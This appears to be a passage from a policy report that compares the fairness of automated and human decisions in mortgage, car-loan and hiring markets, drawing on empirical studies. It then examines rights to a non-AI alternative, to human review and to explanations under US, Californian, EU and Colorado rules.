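Automation looks less beneficial for ordinary mortgages, which involve credit risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million US applications from 2018 and 2019. Each had gone through one of three automated systems used for government-backed loans. These systems estimate the risk of default and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then makes the final decision and can depart from the system's recommendation.

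Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about nine percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The researchers compared increasingly similar applicants to see how much of the gap remained.

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals, percentage points | Hispanic–White gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
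| Also similar finances, loan and lender | 2 | 1 |

If lenders had followed the automated recommendations, the Black–White gap would still have been about nine points, so removing the underwriters would barely have changed this measure of group fairness. Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average, and the systems counted both against them.

Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination more narrowly, as treating people differently because of race when their risk is the same. This is closer to individual fairness. The two-point gap in the bottom row is an upper estimate of such discrimination, because part of it probably reflects factors the researchers could not see, such as savings. The gap was largest at lenders that were also strict with White applicants, and close to zero at the most lenient ones. In the final version, published in 2025, they conclude that differential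 treatment matters less than earlier research suggested. A well-known study by Munnell and co-authors found an unexplained gap of about eight points in the early 1990s, so it is a poor guide to mortgage lending today.

The narrow definition leaves out earlier unfairness, such as workplace discrimination that lowered applicants' wages. It may also miss poor service, which borrowers' survey answers suggest was worse for minority customers. Lenders often justified the unexplained refusals by citing incomplete applications or information they could not verify. An officer who helps some applicants but not others find missing documents can affect the outcome before anyone makes a decision.

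Unexplained gaps in approvals were, if anything, larger at fintech lenders than at traditional lenders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prejudice in face-to-face meetings causes most of the problem. Mortgage lending already limits individual discretion, since loan officers do not make the final decision and most lenders use the same automated systems. The banks in the pandemic programme had much more freedom to decide whom to serve, which may be why automation made a larger difference there.

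The evidence on prices is similarly mixed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, examined mortgages that government-backed bodies buy or insure. They count a higher interest rate as unfair if the borrower's creditworthiness does not explain it. By this standard, Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year too much. The gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap at other lenders for mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest government-backed buyers, but smaller for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) between 2009 and 2015 and for FHA-insured refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019.

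A lender that never meets its borrowers can still charge more in neighbourhoods where people have fewer offers to compare, so applying online does not guarantee an equal price. In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues reported that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals, but the summary of the 2022 version omits this claim. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the estimates of approval gaps in that research did not account for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained difference in interest rates was only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, or a dollar or two a month on a $200,000 loan.

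Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market*, found gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical White borrowers with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. A lender that measured only approvals could therefore look fairer after automating.

### A randomised test with car loans

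*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) provides the cleanest comparison of people and machines, though it did not measure group fairness. It studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly sent each application either to that system or to its human underwriters. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default but paid interest rates 0.44 points higher on average. The machine was clearly better for the lender, but the result for borrowers is ambiguous, because some avoided a loan they could not afford while others paid more than a person would have charged them. Profits and defaults also don't measure how many creditworthy people were refused by the machine or by human decision-makers.

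Some of the human decisions look inconsistent, because two similarly risky borrowers could receive quite different terms depending on whether their loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The lender imposed stricter conditions on high-risk borrowers above that limit. Underwriters, who competed with other lenders for each loan, offered risky borrowers just below it lower rates than the machine did. After three years, the machine's loans near the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

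The machine's advantage was also greatest for difficult cases. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, it earned about 4.1 percentage points more profit than people did, compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest scores. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* confirms that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. This counts against the common assumption that hard cases should go to a person, at least where that person has no additional information. In this market, a car dealer submits the application electronically, and the underwriter may never speak to the borrower.

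People did better than automated systems when the economy changed suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared car loans made before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automated far more of their decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare borrowers just above and just below those scores. Before the pandemic, human and automated decisions led to similar default rates. During the pandemic, defaults on the automated loans rose relative to those on loans decided by people.

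Human underwriters had responded by approving smaller loans with shorter terms. They could also anticipate layoffs in affected industries and give less weight to credit scores that temporary payment relief had inflated, whereas the models still relied on earlier data. In a separate comparison between lenders, defaults at fully automated lenders rose mainly among people with low incomes or low credit scores. Interest rates on automated loans rose for the same people. Khoei did not compare racial groups or men and women. More cautious lending may also have excluded people who would have repaid.

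### Hiring and language models

In hiring, people have sometimes produced fairer outcomes across groups than a model. Jobindex recruiters who skipped the model's list contacted a more even mix of men and women than the model's top picks contained. At the Fortune 500 company that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, recruiters selected a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than a conventional model would have, but a smaller share than the exploring model would have. Whether a non-AI route would be fairer therefore depends on the model it replaces.

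Researchers now test language models for hiring bias in the way they once tested only employers. In the experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-3.5 favored White names by almost exactly the same margin that Kline and co-authors found at large US companies. The two studies had different jobs and overall callback rates, so the match is partly a coincidence. The later models did not show this bias, but Wang, Shen and Thaler found that language models can still disadvantage disabled candidates.

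The results for loans are less reassuring. Bowen, Price and co-authors varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications and gave them to language models. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical White applicants, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. The researchers also found that the disparities could be removed. No loan officers took the same test, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better.

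### Which is easier to check?

Tests like these support one of the main arguments for automation. A company can run the same application through a model thousands of times, changing one detail each time, and see exactly how the result changes. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the file and might behave differently when watched. The outcome test can reveal bias in people's decisions, but only if officers receive cases at random and enough time passes to see how the loans perform.

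Being able to test a model easily helps little unless someone does it. Black and colleagues explain that US financial regulators can routinely inspect lenders' models without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, relies almost entirely on complaints from individuals, who rarely know how a model ranked them. An employer's model may therefore get much less scrutiny than a lender's, even if it is just as easy to test. Fair lending laws also don't cover companies that only sell credit scores, even though one of their scores can affect decisions at many lenders.

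### The same error at every company

A widely used model can repeat the same mistake across many companies, which individual decision-makers cannot do. If one loan officer wrongly refuses an applicant, another might approve the loan, but if every lender uses the same model, they may all wrongly refuse the applicant.

The model in the earlier worked example wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 35% in group B. Suppose each creditworthy applicant applies to three lenders. The table compares a model shared by all three with three officers who make mistakes at the same rates but independently of one another.

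| Creditworthy applicants refused by all three lenders | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All lenders use the same model | 20% | 35% |
| Officers make independent errors | 0.8% | 4.3% |

Each lender would measure the same error rate in both cases, but far fewer people would be left without a loan if the errors were independent. The gap between the groups would also fall from 15 percentage points to 3.5, but it would grow in relative terms. People in group B would be more than five times as likely as those in group A to be refused everywhere, instead of less than twice as likely.

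Real loan officers' errors are correlated, because officers read the same credit reports and may share the same prejudices. In the Lendio data, Black-owned firms whose applications went to a bank were 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no pandemic loan from any lender. Other lenders did not make up for the banks' refusals, even in a programme with thousands of lenders.

Lenders that share a model do not always make the same decisions. Nearly 90% of the mortgage applications that Bhutta and colleagues studied went through the three main automated systems, but lenders added their own requirements. At ten or more of the 100 largest lenders, the unexplained gap in refusals was at least four percentage points for some minority groups, while at others it was close to zero. An applicant refused by one lender might well have succeeded at another. The researchers did not follow applicants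 between lenders, so it is unclear how many met the same error repeatedly. An advantage of a shared system is that correcting it once helps applicants at every company that uses it.

### When people do better, and when automation does

People have the best chance of deciding more fairly when they can get relevant information that the model does not have. The loan officers in Zhejiang could get it by talking to applicants. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were better able to use such details when an applicant had little credit history. A person who judges the same electronic form as the model has no comparable advantage.

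Automation is more likely to help where the decision depends on facts that software can check and where staff would otherwise choose freely among applicants. The pandemic loans met both conditions. Automation is less likely to narrow gaps where it uses data that reflect past disadvantage, as in the mortgage market, or where the company trains it on the wrong goal. At the British lender, changing what staff were rewarded for could also have helped immigrants without the use of a model.

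A sudden change in the economy strengthens the case for keeping people available to make decisions, but a company can't add them quickly. During the pandemic, lenders that used both automated and human underwriting sent more car loans to human underwriters. The increase was modest because their existing staff had little spare time and hiring more was slow and expensive.

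## Who gains from the right to a non-AI alternative?

A non-AI alternative is most likely to help people whom a model serves badly, such as a loan applicant whose foreign credit history the lender's software can't read. It is unlikely to close a gap between large groups, because it changes results only for the people who use it, and the person who decides may be no fairer than the model. Current rules mostly offer someone to talk to or a human reviewer, and rarely guarantee a route in which no model scores the applicant.

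### What the alternative can look like

An applicant might opt out before the decision, so that a loan officer decides instead of the model. A company can also run a separate manual process, such as a paper form or a branch appointment, which anyone may use from the start. Both options remove the model from the decision. A customer who asks for a person instead of a chatbot gets help with a product or a form, but a model may still decide the application.

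Disabled applicants can have a stronger claim to a non-AI alternative. US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which could mean a live interview for someone whose speech impairment makes a voice-analysis tool inaccurate. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the tool rejects disabled people more often. But she usually has to tell the employer about her disability, which some applicants would rather not do.

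A rule can also mention an alternative without requiring anyone to provide it. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to tell candidates how to request a different process. The city's implementing rules do not require employers to grant the request (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

### The American principle

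The best-known statement of the idea is in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles that never had the force of law. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* explains in detail the principle that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". What is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with attention to accessibility and to especially harmful effects. This leaves a lot of room for argument, since an online lender without branches could claim that its customers never expected to deal with a person.

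Under the Blueprint, people should receive clear notice of the alternative, should not have to wait unreasonably long for it, and should not be worse off for choosing it. Organisations should compare the human route's outcomes with the automated system's and publish statistics on who chooses the human route. One of the Blueprint's examples was an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. Many people could not get benefits because no human option was readily available.

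The principle is no longer federal policy. The Trump administration took the Blueprint off the White House website in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. It remains on an archive site, labeled as historical material. In March 2026, the White House proposed a new framework for AI legislation, but none of the six areas that Kim lists in *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles* concerns a human alternative. However, the Blueprint influenced many state and local rules.

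### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California has the broadest opt-out in the United States. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that makes significant decisions about people without real human involvement. These decisions concern lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The agency finalised the rules in July 2025, as Rijo reports, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with those on automated decisions.

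Before using the technology, a company must tell people what it will decide, how they can opt out, and how the company will decide their case if they do. It must provide at least two ways to opt out, keep the steps to a minimum, and not require an account. If someone opts out before the processing starts, the company must not begin it. If they opt out later, it has up to 15 business days to stop. The company must not retaliate against them, and it must usually wait a year before asking them to opt back in.

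Three exceptions remove much of this right:

- A company need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the model's output, considers the information they send in, and has the authority to overturn the decision.
- An employer need not offer one for hiring if it uses the technology only to assess ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.
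- A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay.

Lenders will probably prefer the exception for appeals because it costs less. In the earlier worked example, 2,000 people apply and the model refuses 980. If 5% of all applicants opt out, officers have to decide 100 applications from the beginning. If 5% of those refused appeal, officers have only 49 to review. The lender also keeps its fast automated approvals.

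The hiring exception applies only if the tool works and does not discriminate, but an employer can rely on it without asking a regulator to check this first. The employer must name the exception in its notice, so candidates will know why they can't opt out, but they will have no easy way to tell whether the tool meets the conditions.

Even applicants who successfully opt out may still get a decision that involves AI. A lender could argue that an officer who reads the whole file may also look at a score, because the regulations do not cover tools used with real human involvement. But the regulations forbid the lender from processing an applicant's data with the technology the applicant opted out of, so it is unclear whether the score could come from the same model.

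The rules do not cover some of the people this report is most concerned with. Insurers are exempt for personal information that California's insurance code already covers, so the rules exclude most decisions on policies and claims. The underlying privacy statute also exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that applies to most consumer lenders. The opt-out may therefore help fewer borrowers than the phrase "lending services" implies.

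Earlier drafts of the rules were controversial. The IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that business groups, civil society and Governor Newsom lobbied heavily, and that the final version gave companies more room to use the technology.

### The European right to reach a person

EU law contains a right to human contact that differs from a right to a non-AI alternative. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, consumers using a company's online tools can ask for human intervention before signing a contract. The company must provide it free of charge during business hours, in the same language as its information about the contract. After the contract begins, the right applies only in justified cases, such as when the customer is in serious difficulty.

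"Human intervention" has a narrower meaning here than in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the adviser only has to explain the product and how it would affect the customer's finances. A borrower who reaches an adviser this way may learn that late payments will double the cost of a loan, but the adviser does not have to reconsider a refusal. This can improve individual fairness for someone who can't follow a chatbot's explanation, without changing who gets approved.

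Member states had to apply the directive from June 19, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland signed its version into law two weeks later, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) summarises it as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot.

Ordinary loans may fall outside this right. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a financial product, those rules replace the directive's. Consumer credit has such a law, and a new version took effect on November 20, 2026, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a guide from Malta's consumer authority (MCCAA). For other kinds of purchase, LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) found that EU consumers had no general right to insist on a person instead of a chatbot.

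### What job seekers say they want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered. This design measures how much each feature affects a system's appeal, on average.

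| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask for human review | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
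| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an opt-out about as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%, with any difference smaller than three percentage points. This suggests that they didn't want it mainly to avoid mistakes, since it would then have mattered more in systems that made more of them. They also valued it as much when a human already made the decision as when AI decided alone. People may value having control over how an employer judges them, even if they don't expect a different result.

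Another possible explanation is that the descriptions never mentioned how accurate the human evaluation would be, so respondents had little reason to think it would make fewer mistakes than a poor model. Opting out also had no downside in the experiment, whereas in practice it could mean waiting weeks for an answer. The results show that people like having the option, but not how many would use it.

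### What applicants chose when the choice was real

In a large field experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), most applicants who could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent chose the AI. Two other groups had no choice; one had a human interviewer and the other had the AI. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on 48 job postings for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). In all three groups, a human recruiter evaluated the interview and decided whom to hire.

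*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that a company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. The first two groups totaled 53,660, so about 13,400 applicants had a choice, and nearly four in five of them chose the AI.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Empiricrafting notes in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* that the AI was available immediately and at any hour, while a human interview required an appointment. Jabarian also sees a psychological reason. He told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that many candidates, especially women, reported feeling less judged by the AI, although the study found no evidence that the human recruiters discriminated.

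Applicants rated the AI interviewer as significantly less natural, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

These choices are consistent with the survey of job seekers, who mainly wanted a human to take part in the decision. In the Philippines, a human always made the decision, and applicants chose only whether a human or an AI would ask the questions. They might have chosen differently if the AI had also decided whom to hire.

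Insisting on a human interviewer did not necessarily help an applicant either. Among applicants the company randomly assigned to an interviewer, those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. That is an average over all applicants, so it can't show how those who preferred a human would have done with the AI.

### Applicants who leave when there is no alternative

*Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* describes a field experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Some had to record answers for an AI to evaluate, some had a live online interview, and some had no interview. Requiring the recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The effect was strongest among women and among the best-qualified applicants.

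The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite reactions. The Philippine applicants had a conversation, while the American ones spoke to a camera and got no response. Technology workers may also have had more job offers elsewhere. Because the American applicants faced both a recording and an AI evaluation, the 53% figure does not show how many objected to the AI itself.

An employer could easily overlook how dropout affects group fairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, but only 500 men and 400 women complete the automated interview. The employer then hires 10% of those who completed it in each group, or 50 men and 40 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1 among people who completed the interview, but 0.8 among everyone who applied. Offering a live interview could keep some of the women who dropped out in the process, although a check for biased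 scores would miss them because they were never scored.

### What a person's presence changes

Customers also respond to a human adviser in ways that have little to do with the quality of the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a product that let customers invest in personal loans. In the first stage, bankers saw a model's investment advice and then decided on the final advice. They often changed the type of advice but did not make it better or worse on average.

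In the second stage, the researchers invited customers visiting a branch to invest money provided for the experiment. Each customer made an initial decision, received one of three kinds of advice, and then made a final decision. Some received the model's advice. Others received the version that bankers had finalised, with an accurate description of how it was produced. The rest received that same version labelled as human advice, with no mention of AI.

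Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier investments, and they earned more as a result. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect did not come from a belief that adding a banker's knowledge to the model's output improved the advice. An online experiment also pointed to emotional trust as the main cause.

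Being able to reach a person can therefore help customers who would otherwise be too nervous to follow good advice. It could also harm them by making them more likely to follow bad advice. A customer who calls a lender for reassurance about an expensive loan may then be more willing to sign, whether or not the loan suits her. The EU directive partly guards against this by requiring the lender to explain what would happen if the customer missed payments.

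### When the choice itself becomes evidence

Choosing the human route can reveal information about an applicant that a company may use against them. Jabarian and Reshidi studied this using the data from the Philippines and a mathematical model of how applicants and employers behave. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants tend to choose the interviewer they expect to do better with, so their choice gives information about their strengths.

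If employers ignore whether an applicant chose an AI or a human interviewer, applicants gain. They pick the one that makes them look better, and employers hire more people, including some who are a poor match. If employers take the choice into account without applicants knowing, employers and stronger applicants gain, while weaker applicants lose. When both sides understand what the choice reveals about an applicant, weaker applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

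A lender could draw the same kind of inference. Suppose a file suggests that an applicant has a 92% chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone above 90%. If people who will default are one and a half times as likely to ask for a human as people who will repay, an officer who knows this would lower the estimate:

odds of repayment = (92 ÷ 8) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 7.7 to 1, or a chance of about 88%

The applicant now falls below the threshold because she asked for a person. Once reliable applicants learn that the request counts against them, fewer will ask. Those who still do then look even riskier, which gives the lender a reason to weigh the request more heavily against them. California's ban on retaliation would cover an open penalty, but it is less clear whether it covers an officer who quietly becomes more suspicious.

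"Weaker" in this research means less suitable for the job, not a member of a disadvantaged group, so the results don't directly establish any group disparity. A disparity could arise in lending if members of one group ask for a human more often for reasons unrelated to whether they will repay, such as speaking another language at home. The lender would then mark them down for asking.

Companies can weaken the signal that applicants send by asking for a person to review their application. Chicago Booth suggests that policy might limit how companies use such data, or require them to assign screening methods at random. A lender could mix these applications with a random sample of others and not tell its officers which are which, so the officers couldn't hold the request against anyone. The random sample would also let the lender compare officers' decisions with the model's for similar people,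 which it can't do fairly with applicants who chose human review themselves.

### How little the average moves

In the worked example, the model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Suppose 5% of group B take a human route that approves 50% of them. Group B's overall rate becomes:

(95% × 42%) + (5% × 50%) = 42.4%

When 50 of the 1,000 people in group B use the non-AI route, four more people in the group get a loan, and the selection-rate ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.71. To reach a ratio of 0.8 this way, 750 of the 1,000 would have to use the route, and the lender would then have little use for its model.

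The result also depends on who uses the route. The table adds two variations, with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Who takes the human route | Approved in A | Approved in B | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| 50 typical applicants in B | 600 | 424 | 0.71 |
| 50 applicants in B whom the model serves badly | 600 | 440 | 0.73 |
| 50 typical applicants in B and 150 in A | 612 | 424 | 0.69 |

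In the bottom row, the human route raises approval rates by eight percentage points for its users in both groups, but three times as many people in group A use it, so the disparity grows even though the officers are equally generous to both. This could easily happen, because applicants need to notice the option, understand it and have time to wait. Someone who needs money for rent on Friday, or who doubts that an officer would be on their side, will probably take the instant decision.

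The alternative may also be slower or more expensive even when the company acts in good faith. An officer has to read the file, and a lender may respond by charging higher fees or making applicants wait longer. California's opt-out rules set a deadline for a company to stop using the technology, but not for the human decision that follows. It is too early to know how many people will use the right, since companies do not have to offer it until January.

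The example assumes that officers approve more of group B than the model does, which isn't always true. Among US banks that made pandemic loans, Black-owned firms had a better chance of getting one from an automated lender, so using a right to a human decision would have lowered their chances.

### Protection for particular people

Supporters can accept these figures and still defend the alternative, because its main purpose is individual fairness. In the third row of the table, the model would have approved only 5 of the 50 people who took the human route, while officers approved 25. The lender's overall ratio rose by just 0.03, but these applicants' chances rose from 10% to 50%. They might be recent immigrants, or people whose type of income is rare in the model's training data.

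This argument holds only if the officer has information that the model lacks and people know that the model works badly for them. Someone whose payslip is misread has no reason to opt out in advance. They will learn of the error only after a refusal, when an appeal would be more useful than opting out.

An alternative could also help people who never use it, by putting pressure on the company. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt describe the opt-out as a form of "exit" and the appeal as a form of "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for the two ways unhappy customers can respond to a company. Each opt-out takes up an officer's time at the lender. If each manual decision takes half an hour, 100 opt-outs take 50 hours, and the lender could reduce that time by fixing whatever made people distrust the model.

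However, the lender could cut the cost for less money by making the human route harder to find. In California, it could avoid the opt-out by offering appeals. Hirschman also recognised that exit can weaken voice. If the most confident applicants leave for the human route, the lender loses the people most likely to complain about the model, and those who remain may be worse off. None of the experiments described here tested whether an opt-out leads a company to improve its model.

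The pressure would be more useful if companies recorded which applicants opt out. If 12% of applicants with foreign income opted out but only 2% of others did, the lender would know where to look for a problem. The statistics the Blueprint called for, on who chooses the human alternative, would have provided this kind of evidence. Applicants need figures too, because they can't sensibly choose between an officer and a model without knowing how each treats people like them. California's notice must explain how the alternative process works, but it does not have to include approval rates for either route.

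## Does an appeal to a person correct unfair decisions?

An appeal can correct a mistake in one person's case, and in US health insurance a large share of the people who appeal win. But few people appeal, so most wrongful refusals stand and gaps between groups barely change. People who appeal don't have to predict a model's mistake, as people who opt out do, but they have to discover it afterwards, and companies' explanations often don't help them do that.

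### The steps of an appeal

When the model refuses the loan applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt, five things have to happen before an appeal corrects the decision.

| Step | What she needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that a model influenced the refusal and that she can appeal | She assumes the refusal is final |
| Reasons | To know that the debts on her file caused it | She sends more payslips, which don't help |
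| Facts | A way to prove that the debt is not hers | The officer rereads the same wrong file and refuses again |
| New decision | An officer with the authority to approve the loan | A call-centre employee agrees with her but can't change anything |
| Remedy | The loan in time to use it, and a corrected record | She has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or the same debt blocks her next application |

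A wrongly refused applicant must get through all five steps to get a remedy, so moderate losses at each step compound. If 80% of the applicants who reach each step get through it, only about 33% (0.8^5) get a remedy.

Some people never appeal against an unfair decision. A borrower who pays too high a rate, for example, may not realise that anything went wrong. Appeals also correct mainly wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone challenges a loan that they should not have received.

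A quick review matters most when the decision cuts off someone's income. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it, or pay compensation if reversal is no longer possible. Few other rules on automated decisions specify a remedy.

### What Article 22 and the Court of Justice require

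Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest certain solely automated decisions, but it doesn't specify how the company must handle the challenge or what evidence should change the result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) quotes two legal scholars who call the right "barely articulated".

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the second step, reasons, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least had not adequately explained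 why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

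If the lender tells the applicant with the stranger's debt only that it considered her income, debts and payment history, she learns nothing she could challenge. If it tells her that the model counted £9,000 of debt and would have approved her with less than £4,000, she can see that the figure is wrong. The Court's reasoning favours the second explanation, because the Court held that people have a right to this information so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3).

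Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The applicant may still have to wait for the regulator's or court's decision before she has anything to base an appeal on.

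### The new right for borrowers

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives consumer borrowers a broader right from November 20, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* describes this as a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must also tell applicants about this right, which covers the first step of an appeal.

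Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the directive's word "involves" sets a much lower bar than the GDPR's "solely". If an officer reads the whole file and a model's score and then refuses the loan, the refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant can still ask for a review under the directive. A lender therefore can't avoid appeals by involving an officer earlier.

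The directive depends on national laws, and some countries are late in adapting theirs. In October 2026 the European Commission gave Spain two months to do so, as Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported. It is too early to know how many borrowers ask for a review or how lenders respond.

### Reconsideration in Colorado

From January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 gives job candidates a similar right if a tool the law covers influenced their rejection. They can ask for a human review and correct inaccurate personal data. The ban on using AI in the review could make the second decision more independent than the first, although the reviewer may still know that the model rejected the candidate.

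Because of the deadlines, candidates who win a review could still end up without the job. If a candidate waits for the employer's notice, and then for an answer to a request for more information, before asking for a review, the result might come about 90 days after the rejection. By then the employer has probably hired someone else.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who studies such rights, commented on a draft of Colorado's rules in October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argues that a candidate who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. A candidate told that the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve could check the record or argue that other work should count. The comment also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and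 having reviewers record what they considered at the time.

### Rights to reasons without a review

Other laws require companies to give reasons but not to make a new decision. US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons must relate only to factors that the lender's system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The US consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that the requirement also applies when lenders use complex algorithms. An applicant who receives accurate reasons can ask the lender to reconsider, but the rule doesn't require the lender to do so.

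Article 86 of the EU AI Act will let people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives December 2, 2027 as the new starting date. The article contains no right to a review, but an explanation could help rejected job candidates find grounds for a challenge under other laws. Górski argues that the article won't cover consumer credit, since it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation.

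### When a lawful explanation doesn't reveal the error

Several papers from 2026 argue that the explanations companies typically generate can satisfy the law without helping anyone show that a decision was wrong. The simplest type is a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved if your income were £5,000 higher". Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases similar to the applicant's, to estimate which facts raised or lowered the score. A third, called Anchors, looks for a few facts that were enough to determine the result.

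Freiesleben and colleagues prove that all three methods, even combined with sound intuitions about how lending should work, reveal only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. For example, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances, that looks like a mistake. The model may well be wrong about some similar applicants, but it could still be right to refuse this one. Intuitions can also mislead, since two nearly identical applicants may deserve different answers if one is 17 and the other 18.

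*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a related objection to LIME and a similar method called SHAP. Both build an approximation of the model after the decision. An applicant who successfully disputes the explanation has shown only that the approximation is wrong, so the lender can reply that the model worked differently.

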